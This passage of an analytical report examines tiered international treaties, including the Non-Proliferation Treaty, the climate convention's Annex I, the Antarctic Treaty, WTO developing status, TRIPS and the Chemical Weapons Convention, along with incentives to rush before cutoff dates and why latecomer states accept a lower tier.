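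Japan left at the first date the treaty allowed. Resentment of the ratio was plainly a factor, since the Japanese government gave it as the reason. But Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, so a more generous ratio might not have kept it in the treaty.

### Annex I of the climate convention

The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* of 1992 lists the countries that must take the lead in cutting greenhouse gases. Its Annex I originally listed 35 countries and the European Economic Community. The countries were the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the former communist countries of Europe. A shorter list, Annex II, leaves out the former communist countries. Those on it must also provide money to developing countries. The reason given in the preamble for this division is that the largest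 share of past and current emissions had come from developed countries.

That reason was based on conditions in 1992. The drafters expected to revisit the lists, and the convention required a review by the end of 1998. But UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998) records that any change needed "the approval of the Party concerned", so nobody could move a country into Annex I against its will. By September 1998, no further country had asked to join it.

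Later notes to the annexes in United Nations (1992) show that the lists have changed little. Six countries joined Annex I in 1998, including the Czech Republic and Slovakia, the successors to Czechoslovakia. Malta followed in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013. All eight are European. South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states stayed off Annex I as they grew rich.

Turkey has tried for most of the convention's history to get off its lists. As an OECD member, it was placed on both, and it refused to join the convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to remove it from Annex II. UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties included in Annex* (2021) contains its later request to leave Annex I as well. Turkey's emissions in the early 1990s were 3.88 tonnes per head, against an average of 14.37 for Annex I. Four countries that had joined the OECD since 1992 were not on the Annex I list, and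 neither were half of the world's ten largest emitters. Turkey also counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol. It was still listed in Annex I when it ratified the Paris Agreement in October 2021.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave the list real force by setting binding limits for Annex I countries only. Industrialised countries were to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels by the period 2008 to 2012, according to a notice reproduced by MCTIC, Brazil's science ministry. The baseline year mattered here too, because Soviet industry collapsed soon after 1990 and Russia could therefore meet its target without cutting emissions.

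Five months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound developed countries without setting commitments for developing ones in the same period. The United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no limit, became the largest emitter in about 2006. Canada withdrew in 2011, and Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Belarus volunteered for a binding target, and the parties adopted an amendment in 2006 to give it one, but too few ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

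The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the list. Every party sets its own pledge and must submit a new, more ambitious one every five years. Developed countries should still lead and must still provide finance, but the agreement does not specify which countries are developed. Removing the list brought China, India and the United States under one set of procedures, but it let each country decide how much to do. Parties do not always follow even these procedures. By September 2025, only 57 of 194 had submitted the pledges due that February, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a survey of how treaties end.

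The looser terms did not keep every large emitter in, either. The United States' second withdrawal from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The country is also due to leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it will leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

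### Earning a vote in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 also divides its parties, but newcomers can join the group that makes decisions. The twelve countries that wrote the treaty had carried out research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, and they have a permanent right to take part in decisions. Any other party can take part for as long as it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", such as setting up a research station or sending an expedition.

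Poland was the first country to qualify for a vote under the Antarctic Treaty after the original 12, in 1977. West Germany, Brazil, India and China followed over the next eight years, and by 2025 the voting group had grown to 29 of the treaty's 58 parties. The remaining parties may attend the meetings but cannot take part in decisions, which need the agreement of all 29 voting members. The group has made rules for the whole continent, including a ban on mining agreed in 1991.

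The founders of the Antarctic Treaty keep their decision rights even if they stop doing research there. Belgium closed its station in 1967 and didn't open another until 2009, but it kept its rights throughout. A newcomer could in principle lose its rights by stopping research, although none has lost them. Seven of the founders also claim parts of Antarctica. The treaty leaves those claims as they stood and forbids new ones, so a country that earns a vote today still cannot claim land.

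The test is also less open because the existing members judge whether a candidate has passed it. They have sometimes been generous, as when they admitted the Netherlands in 1990 without a station of its own. But they have admitted nobody since the Czech Republic in 2014, and at their 2024 meeting they could not agree on either Canada or Belarus, even though Canada does plenty of polar research. Because the 29 members decide by consensus, a dispute about something else can keep a qualified candidate out.

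### Declaring oneself a developing country

The World Trade Organization (WTO) neither lists nor defines developing countries. A member announces that it is developing and may then use the lighter terms that many WTO agreements offer, such as longer deadlines or higher ceilings on farm subsidies. Other members can object in a particular negotiation, but no body rules on the claim. About two thirds of the members call themselves developing.

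A country that joins the WTO late gains less by declaring itself a developing country, because it has to negotiate its terms of entry with the existing members. Developing members could ordinarily spend up to 10 per cent of the value of farm output on certain subsidies, and developed members up to 5 per cent. China had to accept a limit of 8.5 per cent when it joined in 2001.

No WTO rule makes a member give up developing-country status, so other governments have had to bargain for it. In March 2019 Brazil agreed to forgo special treatment in future WTO talks in return for American support for its bid to join the OECD. That July President Donald Trump threatened to stop treating certain richer members as developing, and South Korea made a similar promise to Brazil's in October. On 23 September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, said in New York that China would not seek new special treatment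 in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps its terms under existing agreements, but Li's statement removes an objection that the United States had raised to new ones.

A later WTO agreement, on customs procedures, divided the single category into smaller ones. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017, each developing member sorts its duties into those it will carry out at once, those it needs more time for, and those it needs both more time and help with. It must then set dates for the duties in the last two groups. A country with efficient ports but a weak appeals system can therefore take on the port duties early and the appeals duties later.

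### Patent deadlines for the poorest countries

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, gives every member a deadline based on its level of development. It took effect in 1995 and requires members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks to a common standard. Developed countries had until 1996 to comply and developing countries until 2000. Developing countries that did not yet grant patents on certain kinds of product, such as medicines, had until 2005 to start. India used the full period and changed its law in 2005. Until then, its companies made cheap copies of medicines patented elsewhere.

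The least developed countries received a grace period until 2006, which members have since extended to July 2013, then July 2021, and then July 2034. A separate extension for medicines runs to 2033. Refusing an extension is difficult because, under the text, the TRIPS council "shall" grant one when a least developed country gives good reasons for it. Members granted the first general extension on the condition that countries not weaken the protection they already gave, but by 2013 this had become only a statement of intent.

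A country loses the TRIPS exemption when it leaves the UN's list of least developed countries, even if that happens before 2034. The UN reviews the list every three years, judging countries by income, health and education, and economic vulnerability. Only eight countries had left it by the end of 2024. The extensions are easy to defend because these countries are poor and import most of their technology. They also cost patent holders little, which helps explain why richer members kept agreeing to them.

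### Destroying chemical weapons on a timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and forbids every party from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It gave states that already had them time to destroy them. These states had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous stocks within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. The parties could extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012. Each state with chemical weapons had to admit inspectors and pay to destroy its own weapons.

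Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Albania finished destroying its stockpile in July 2007, a few months late, and South Korea and India finished within their extensions. Russia and the United States, which had declared most of the total, missed the 2012 limit, beyond which the convention allowed no extension. In December 2011 its members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue under closer reporting, without declaring anyone in breach. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States, the last declared holder, in July 2023.

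The American delay was caused more by engineering and local politics than by any wish to keep the weapons. Residents near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed burning the chemicals, so the army had to design and build plants to neutralise them instead. The interim deadlines helped outsiders tell delay from cheating, because inspectors could measure how much had been destroyed by each date.

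Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, progress in destroying stocks could be measured only against what a state had declared. Syria joined in 2013, after the original ten-year destruction period had ended, and had to destroy its stocks within months. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

### The treaties side by side

| Treaty | What decides a state's position | Date that counts | Duration | How a state can move |
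|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A nuclear test | Before 1 January 1967 | Indefinite | Amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state can block |
| Montreal Protocol | Developing status and low consumption | Up to 1 January 1999 | A delay for each group of chemicals | Decision of the parties |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Size of existing fleet | 12 November 1921 | Expired in 1936 | New agreement among all five |
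| Climate convention, Annex I | Place on a list | 1992 | No end date | Amendment, with the state's consent |
| Paris Agreement | The state's own pledge | Every five years | No end date | By choice |
| Antarctic Treaty | Founding membership or research | 1959 for founders, none for others | No end date | Research, then approval by all members with a vote |
| WTO developing status | The state's own declaration | None | No end date | By choice |
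| TRIPS, least developed countries | Place on a UN list | Reviewed every three years | To 2034, originally 2006 | Removal from the UN list |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Possession of a stockpile | When the state joins | Ten years, in practice 26 | By destroying the stockpile |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington treaty and Annex I rank states by where they stood at a past date. As navies and economies changed, the Washington and Annex I rankings came to look arbitrary, and governments abandoned the Washington ratio and stopped using the Annex I list to set limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ranking has become outdated more slowly, partly because few countries have built nuclear weapons since.

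Two of the treaties gave a group of states extra time and then had to extend it. The deadline slipped by sixteen years for chemical weapons and has slipped by twenty-eight so far for TRIPS. Only the chemical weapons delay ended in full compliance. The states holding those weapons had fixed quantities to destroy and inspectors counting them, whereas a poor country has no agreed first step towards a patent system. The weapons also had little military value left for the states that finished destroying them, so the case is weak evidence about what governments would do with a weapon they still wanted.

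Nine arrangements are too few to separate these causes. The table contains only one ratio, which ended under a Japanese government that had turned against most of its international commitments. The arrangements differ as much in subject, from battleships to patents, as in their rules, and well-known treaties are not a random sample of all treaties. The cases can show that an outcome is possible, such as a great power destroying a whole class of weapons years after its deadline, but not how often it happens.

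## The rush to qualify before a cutoff

A cutoff date or baseline set in the future can increase the activity a treaty is meant to limit. In 1921 Hughes proposed to measure each navy by the ships it had on the day he spoke, so no government could improve its share by starting more. If he had chosen a date two years ahead, every navy would have had a reason to build more ships before then.

### When hurrying pays

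A state that expects a cutoff can carry on at its usual pace or pay extra to qualify in time. The extra cost may include wasted money, accidents and alarmed neighbours. Hurrying pays when

chance of qualifying in time × value of the status > extra cost of hurrying.

Suppose hurrying gives a state a 0.4 chance of qualifying before the cutoff, the status is worth 100, and hurrying costs an extra 30. The expected gain is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is more than 30, so the state should hurry. If the chance drops to 0.2, the expected gain is only 20, so it should not. After the cutoff, the chance and the expected gain are both zero, however valuable the status is.

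A hurrying state's chance of qualifying depends partly on whether governments agree a treaty. If the chance of agreement is 0.5, and a hurrying state would then have a 0.8 chance of meeting the date, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. News that talks are going well can raise a state's estimate of this chance enough to start a rush before anyone has drafted a date. The value of hurrying depends on how much it adds to the chance the state already had. If a state had a 0.1 chance of qualifying anyway, hurrying adds only 0.3. When qualifying is worth 100 and hurrying costs 30, that increase just covers the cost.

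A future baseline gives more states a reason to change their behavior than a future cutoff does. Only a state close to the qualifying threshold can gain by rushing to meet a cutoff, but any state can raise its baseline a little by producing or consuming more in the years that count.

### Forests and fisheries

The best evidence comes from the pine forests of North Carolina. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage the habitat of a protected species living on their land, but they may cut trees where the species has not yet arrived. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether owners cut pines early to keep out the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Protecting the habitat of one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales.

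Their condition for early cutting, γδ(D − A) > C, has the same form as the one above. γ is the chance that woodpeckers arrive, and δ is the chance that officials then find them. D is the value of the timber, A is what the land would earn under the restrictions, and C is the cost of cutting too soon.

Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private plots in 1984–85 and 1989–90, and counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot. After allowing for the timber's age and value, they estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being cut between the surveys if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were 171. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years earlier on average. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners cut decades early than that everyone cut slightly early. They estimate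 that owners cut between 5,000 and 15,000 extra acres in six years, which might have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known woodpecker habitat were more inclined to cut. But Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. By then the government had drafted rules that halved the acreage an owner had to protect. From 1995 it also promised no further restrictions to owners who looked after their existing woodpeckers. Both changes reduced what an owner stood to lose by waiting, so the decline in early cutting fits the model, though that doesn't prove the changes caused it.

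An announcement alone can start a rush. Landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, felled mature pines after officials told them that mapmakers were looking for woodpecker habitat, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). In 1999 the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Lueck and Michael report that within a few months landowners had developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year.

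Skippers who expect fishing quotas have the opposite incentive, to catch more in the years that will determine their share. About nine in ten of the world's major fisheries with individual quotas have allocated at least some of those quotas based on past catch. The environmental writer Beder objects that this gives the largest quotas to the boats that fished least sustainably.

The evidence that skippers do so is mixed. *A synthetic control approach to estimate the effect* (Lawson and Smith, 2023) studied seven high-seas stocks managed by one international tuna body. It compared each stock with a weighted blend of similar stocks that had no quota, to estimate what would have happened without one. Of the five credible comparisons, three suggested that quotas reduced fish deaths from fishing and two suggested that quotas increased them. The paper also found an "anticipatory race-for-fish" before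 some quotas began, but a decline in fishing before others. Even the race may partly reflect crews catching what they could before a limit began, rather than seeking a larger share.

### Refrigerants and their by-products

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could destroy the HFC-23 and sell credits for the avoided emissions. The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, each worth one credit. A factory that produced 3 kilograms of HFC-23 with every 100 kilograms of refrigerant therefore earned about 0.35 credits per kilogram of refrigerant, or about $4.56 at $13 a credit. The Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, calculated a similar figure of $4.50, more than twice what the refrigerant cost to make.

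The scheme's designers had tried to stop factories from making more gas just to destroy it. A UN climate spokesperson told Inside Climate News that no new plants could qualify and that past production capped the credits (*China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty*, 2010). The cap was generous because it used each plant's highest output in three past years, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Additional information REV0186* (2010).

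Setting the baseline in the past stopped factories from racing to raise their caps, but it didn't stop them from producing up to those caps. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits. Carbon Market Watch's *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) reports that their yearly output of refrigerant very often just reached or exceeded the amount eligible for credits. The overall damage to the climate may have been small, because the same rules gave no credit for some real reductions.

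For the Montreal Protocol's later baselines, the parties chose years that were still in the future. In 2007 they based developing countries' HCFC limits on average consumption in 2009 and 2010. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the first group of developing countries has HFC limits that depend largely on its consumption from 2020 to 2022. If a country in that group consumed an extra million tonnes, in carbon dioxide equivalent, in each of those three years, its limit would be a million tonnes higher each year from 2024 to 2028. The limit would then be 900,000 tonnes higher each year until the next cut, and the difference would shrink with each later cut. By the end of 2044, the higher limits would have allowed the country to consume an extra 16.4 million tonnes, more than five times the 3 million extra tonnes it consumed in the baseline years.

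There is little direct evidence that countries or companies exploited this. A race for a higher baseline could explain why developing countries' HFC consumption fell after 2022, but so could companies preparing for the 2024 freeze. The HCFC years are just as hard to interpret, because demand for air conditioning was growing and carbon credits were already rewarding HCFC-22 production. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2007) urged officials under the two treaties to work together to remove that incentive.

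### Whether India tried to test in time

India is the most likely case of a state that might have tested a nuclear device to qualify under the NPT. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) reports that in 1960 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru asked Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, how long it would take to build a bomb. Bhabha said about a year, and Nehru told him not to build one until ordered to. The Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves* says Bhabha wrote in April 1964 that nobody had sent the government a paper proposing to make nuclear weapons.

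China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, changed the debate in India. Bhabha argued on the radio for a nuclear deterrent, and a foreign ministry working paper called for "some kind of a counterblast". The ministry's leaders rejected the paper. Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed nuclear weapons but let Bhabha work towards a "peaceful" nuclear explosive.

Bhabha estimated that India could explode a device within eighteen months of a political decision. If he was right, a decision by June 1965 would have allowed a test before the end of 1966. His estimates were probably optimistic, since he was trying to win support for the project. But in 1966 a British government panel also concluded that India had almost everything it needed, and that a single test would cost only about £1 million.

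No such decision came, and the records show several pressures against one. India fought a war with Pakistan in 1965, then suffered drought and a shortage of foreign currency. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. The United States released food aid one month at a time, and its officials delayed a contract for reactor fuel, hoping to soften India's position on non-proliferation. In March 1966 President Lyndon Johnson warned the new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that it would be hard for the United States to aid a country that was building nuclear weapons.

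India's leaders also had no published deadline, because no draft named a date until August 1967. Officials in Delhi could still have guessed from the American draft of 1965 that a test before the treaty opened for signature would count. But in June 1966 India's negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, told visiting American scientists that the treaty was not urgent because it would leave things as they were.

It is unclear whether anyone in Delhi argued for a test in order to qualify. Kumar, a historian of India's decision to reject the treaty, treats why India did not test before 1967 as an open question and notes that few official records are available. He suggests that the leadership may have misjudged the treaty's effects or hoped for a more balanced text. Krepon offers the simpler explanation that India "makes momentous decisions slowly". In June 1974, a month after India's first test, its ambassador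 in Paris told a French official that India had been ready to test since 1967. Even if that is true, India may have become ready only after the cutoff.

Weiss thinks the cutoff probably settled India's opposition to the treaty, because it counted China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India. The timing counts against this. In April 1967, four months before the cutoff date appeared in a draft, Gandhi wrote to President Charles de Gaulle of France that China's military power made it impossible for India to renounce nuclear weapons. In May her secretary, L. K. Jha, advised against giving up the nuclear option permanently, whatever security guarantees India received.

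Papers from April 1968, described in IDSA's *NPT@50*, suggest that a different cutoff date would not have persuaded India to join the treaty. M. A. Husain, who had represented India at the Geneva talks, listed the government's public objections, which concerned existing arsenals, disarmament, peaceful uses and inspection, but not the cutoff. He also advised India's delegates not to propose amendments, in case this implied a commitment to sign.

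Other countries came less close. Australian atomic energy officials believed they could build a weapon "on short notice", according to the National Security Archive, but the prime minister's complaint was about how long the treaty would last. Israel preferred to keep its nuclear status ambiguous, which an open test would have made impossible.

### Remedies and what they cost

Drafters can make a baseline harder to inflate by averaging several years. Suppose a country normally consumes 10,000 tonnes a year and adds 3,000 in one year. Its baseline rises by 3,000 tonnes if only that year counts, but by only 1,000 if the baseline is a three-year average. Choosing the highest of the three years, as the carbon credit rules did, would raise it by the full 3,000. But averaging penalises growth. A country whose consumption rises from 10,000 to 20,000 and then 30,000 tonnes gets a baseline of 20,000,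 a third below its current level, even if it never tried to manipulate the baseline.

A ceiling per head limits how much a country can gain by consuming more before its baseline is set. Under the Montreal Protocol's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head, a country at the limit gains nothing by consuming more, while one at 0.2 can still raise its baseline by half. Ceilings also hurt countries that depend heavily on a chemical, and they allow populous countries large total baselines. They don't help when a country's status depends on a single event, such as a nuclear test.

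A government can prepare a domestic rule in secret and announce it on the day it takes effect, so nobody has time to react, but then it can't consult the people affected. Secrecy is harder in a treaty, because the drafters often need the consent of the states with the most reason to rush. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle the NPT's cutoff date in private because both had already qualified by testing nuclear weapons. If one of the negotiating states had been close to its first test, the talks would have given it advance warning.

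A retroactive date is the most reliable remedy, since nobody can change what they did before it. It works best where good records already exist, such as logs of past catches or seismic traces of a nuclear explosion. But if states come to expect retroactive dates, they may rush to qualify before talks begin. American fishery managers deal with this by publishing a "control date" when they first consider limiting a fishery, and warning that later catches may not count. The warning comes early enough to discourage speculative fishing, but boats that joined after the date for ordinary reasons can lose out too.

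The biggest drawback of a retroactive date is that it looks arbitrary to the states it excludes. A state that reaches the threshold a month after the cutoff may have the same capability as one that reached it a month before, and it could not have known that the month would matter. The UN appeal that the State Department cited in defence of the NPT's date gave states at most 58 days' notice and mentioned no cutoff. India found the date especially hard to accept because China had tested only 26 months before it.

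Fishers who think a quota is unfair can sue. Iudicello (2016) describes twenty years of lawsuits over American catch quotas, in which federal managers won more often than they lost. A state that objects to a treaty's cutoff has no comparable court, but it can refuse to join.

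## Why latecomers accept a lower tier, and when they stop

A state that refuses to join a tiered treaty keeps its freedom but gives up whatever membership would have brought it. It gains by joining, even on worse terms than the founders have, if

security from rivals' restraint + technology + money + avoided penalties ≥ chance of getting the capability × its value − cost of trying.

The left side is what membership gives the state, and the right side is what it expects from staying out and seeking the capability. A state that resents its lower tier can count that resentment as a further drawback of joining.

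Latecomers may accept a lower tier without being paid to. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily" but had no desire to. The decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them, according to Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008). The United States had to do more to persuade South Korea, which had announced that it would buy a French plant able to separate plutonium. It blocked the deal by threatening to cut off fuel and equipment for a Korean reactor and promising to keep American troops in the country.

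### How the price rises

Suppose a state values a weapon at 100 and membership of a treaty at 40: 25 for its neighbour's restraint, 10 for civilian technology and 5 for avoiding penalties. As the technology spreads, an attempt to build the weapon becomes cheaper and more likely to succeed.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cost of trying | 40 | 30 | 15 |
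| Value of staying out | −10 | 30 | 75 |
| Value of membership | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Extra payment or penalty needed | None | None | 35 |

In year 0 the state would lose by trying to build the weapon, so it would join even if the treaty offered nothing. In year 10 it joins only because of the benefits the treaty offers. By year 20 the founders must add 35 in payments or penalties to keep it in, and if its restraint is worth only 30 to them, they will let it leave. Keeping twenty such states in the treaty would take 700 in payments or penalties. By then some of them could also sell the technology to the others, which would weaken the penalties.

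This is the formal case for acting before a capability spreads. It assumes, among other things, that the capability keeps its value. Chemical weapons became less valuable, so their owners probably wanted less in return for giving them up.

Signing early also doesn't fix the price of a state's membership. The state can reconsider every year whether to stay, and a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice. A state that joined for nothing in year 0 will still need another 35 in year 20 to stay. If it sees this coming, it may ask for the money at the start or, as Italy and West Germany did in 1967, refuse a permanent commitment. Joining early therefore helps the founders only if membership makes it harder to leave. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one way this can happen. A new government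 may regret its predecessor's signature, but to act on that it would have to expel the inspectors, which would reveal its plans to countries that might stop it by force.

Latecomers can also come to demand less in return for accepting a lower tier. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Algeria all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s, after staying out for more than twenty years while nuclear technology spread. And founders who act early know less about what they are regulating, as the treaty's article on peaceful nuclear explosions showed.

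### Free riders, private deals and enforcement

The condition includes rivals' restraint as a benefit of joining, but outsiders may benefit from it too. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), using a model in which a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simple version of the model, cutting pollution costs a state 25 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 10. Two states would lose by cooperating, since each would spend 25 for benefits of 20. Three would gain 5 each. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and the one that left would lose its gain of 5, so all three stay. But a fourth state already gets 30 without cutting, and would get only 40 − 25 = 15 if it joined. It therefore stays out, and the treaty has three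 members however many states there are. Barrett found that treaties of this kind attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no treaty at all.

A penalty on outsiders can change this. In the example, any penalty above 15 makes joining better for every remaining state. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits put similar pressure on countries that imported their CFCs. Free riding is probably a smaller problem with nuclear weapons, because a neighbour's restraint often depends on one's own.

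Verdier's model starts from such pairs of neighbours. Each pair has a level of rivalry, *z*, and a nuclear weapon costs *c* to build. A state that arms alone gains *z* − *c*, and its unarmed neighbour loses *z*. If both arm, each loses *c*, and if neither does, both get zero. The founders of the treaty offer a reward, *a*, for giving up the weapon and threaten outsiders with a penalty, *d*. A state joins if

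*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

The inequality is the same whether or not the neighbour joins. With a rivalry of 10 and a building cost of 4, the reward and the penalty must add up to at least 6. If the cost falls to 1, they must add up to at least 9.

As in Thompson and Verdier's model, tailored deals save on payments but cost more to negotiate. Verdier finds that under a range of conditions they do best by combining three methods:

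- **A single treaty** for states that would give up the weapon cheaply. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly, and access to American fuel for research reactors was reason enough.
- **Private deals on top of the treaty** for states with a higher price, such as the NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, which had American defence guarantees.
- **Exclusion and penalties** for states whose price is more than the founders will pay, such as India, Pakistan and Israel.

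In this model, if the founders use penalties on outsiders to bring states in, and cut the reward for joining to match, members have less to lose when inspectors catch them cheating. Suppose arming would gain a state 6, and a cheat has an even chance of escaping detection. If the reward is 4 and the penalty for staying out is 2, the founders need a penalty of 8 to deter cheating. If they cut the reward to 2 and raise the penalty for staying out to 4, the penalty for cheating has to rise to 10. States that join under pressure therefore need closer inspection or harsher punishment than states that join for the benefits.

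Verdier tested the model on the dates when countries ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, using up to 157 countries, of which 151 had joined. Countries in a long-running rivalry ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than similar countries without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent. But members of the Rio Pact, which links the United States with Latin America, were slower to ratify than other countries, and Verdier had no ready explanation for this.

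Richer and larger countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, also ratified more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in income per head lowered the ratification rate by 35 per cent. This fits the claim that states are harder to bring in when weapons are more affordable. But the comparison is between rich and poor countries, which differ in many other ways, and it doesn't show what happens when the weapon itself becomes cheaper.

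The model treats the nuclear powers as a single player, although the two most important ones were enemies. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why the United States and the Soviet Union worked together. Some scholars see the treaty as a grand bargain that most states accept willingly, and others see it as a cartel that the superpowers impose. Coe and Vaynman argue that it could not have worked without both. A few states wanted the bomb whatever the others did, and only joint pressure from the superpowers could restrain them. But the superpowers could apply that pressure only because most other states complied without it. For example, if coercing a state takes 10 units of effort and the superpowers will spend no more than 60 between them, they can coerce six holdouts but not thirty.

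Each superpower also needed to know that the other would restrain its allies. If Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow let its own build weapons, the Soviet side would have gained. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers changed their minds because two allies, France and China, became harder to manage once they had the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers reached agreement because each could by then destroy the other. If Nuti is right, such collusion can happen again only between rivals who are roughly equal and afraid of each other, whereas Coe and Vaynman's account implies that any bad experience with newly armed allies could lead to it.

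### Whether the treaty restrained its members

The simplest evidence is the treaty's record. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But if most members never wanted the bomb, the record would look much the same without the treaty.

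Statistical studies disagree about whether the treaty reduces proliferation. Of thirteen that CSIS counts, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers often have to guess when one began or ended. Because few countries have ever built a nuclear bomb, reclassifying a handful of cases can reverse a result.

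In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that joined the treaty and those that didn't. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, estimated how likely each country was to ratify given its circumstances, and matched cases inside the treaty with similar ones outside it. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

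The main objection is that matching can only use what researchers can observe. Two countries may have the same income, rivals and alliances, while only one government secretly wants a bomb. If the country that doesn't want one joins and the other stays out, the treaty will appear to have prevented a bomb that the member never wanted. This is a serious worry because Verdier found that the states with the most reason to want the bomb were the slowest to ratify. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, found the same pattern in regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. Among the 109 states eligible to join one, those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify.

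Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they could not measure every relevant difference, but argue that the unmeasured ones would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their finding. CSIS considers their work the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that there may be no definite answer because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random.

A comparison of members with non-members could also understate the treaty's effect. If the superpowers pressed outsiders as well as members to give up their programmes, proliferation would fall in both groups and the gap between them would shrink. Coe and Vaynman looked instead at how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or broke the rules. They found the reactions their theory predicts, and conclude that the arrangement, including the coercion, substantially reduced proliferation.

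Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is good evidence that membership restrained some states, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. The estimate also can't separate the effect of the treaty's text from the effects of the guarantees, fuel supplies and threats that came with it.

### When restraint breaks down

A member can lose its reasons for staying even if its own ambitions don't change. In the example above, membership was worth 40, and 25 of that came from the neighbour's restraint. If the neighbour leaves in year 10, membership is worth only 15, less than the 30 the state expects from going its own way. One departure can therefore cause another. Kaplow (2014) adds that states usually cannot see directly whether others are complying. Where each state's restraint depends on the others', news about the treaty's overall record can change a state's behaviour even if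 its own rivals haven't changed theirs.

The founders can also lose the ability to reward or punish. From 1977 the main nuclear exporters fell out. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell the plants that enrich it or separate plutonium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years. Verdier finds that countries ratified the treaty at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991. Iraq, a member, employed some 7,000 people in a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed for nearly a decade. The ratification rate recovered after the exporters reunited and tightened inspections in the 1990s.

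The timing fits the argument that penalties and inspections held the treaty together. But the Cold War ended in the same years that the exporters reunited, and its end may explain much of the recovery. Verdier's statistics cannot easily separate the two effects, because the variable for the exporters' quarrel covers almost exactly the years before the Soviet collapse.

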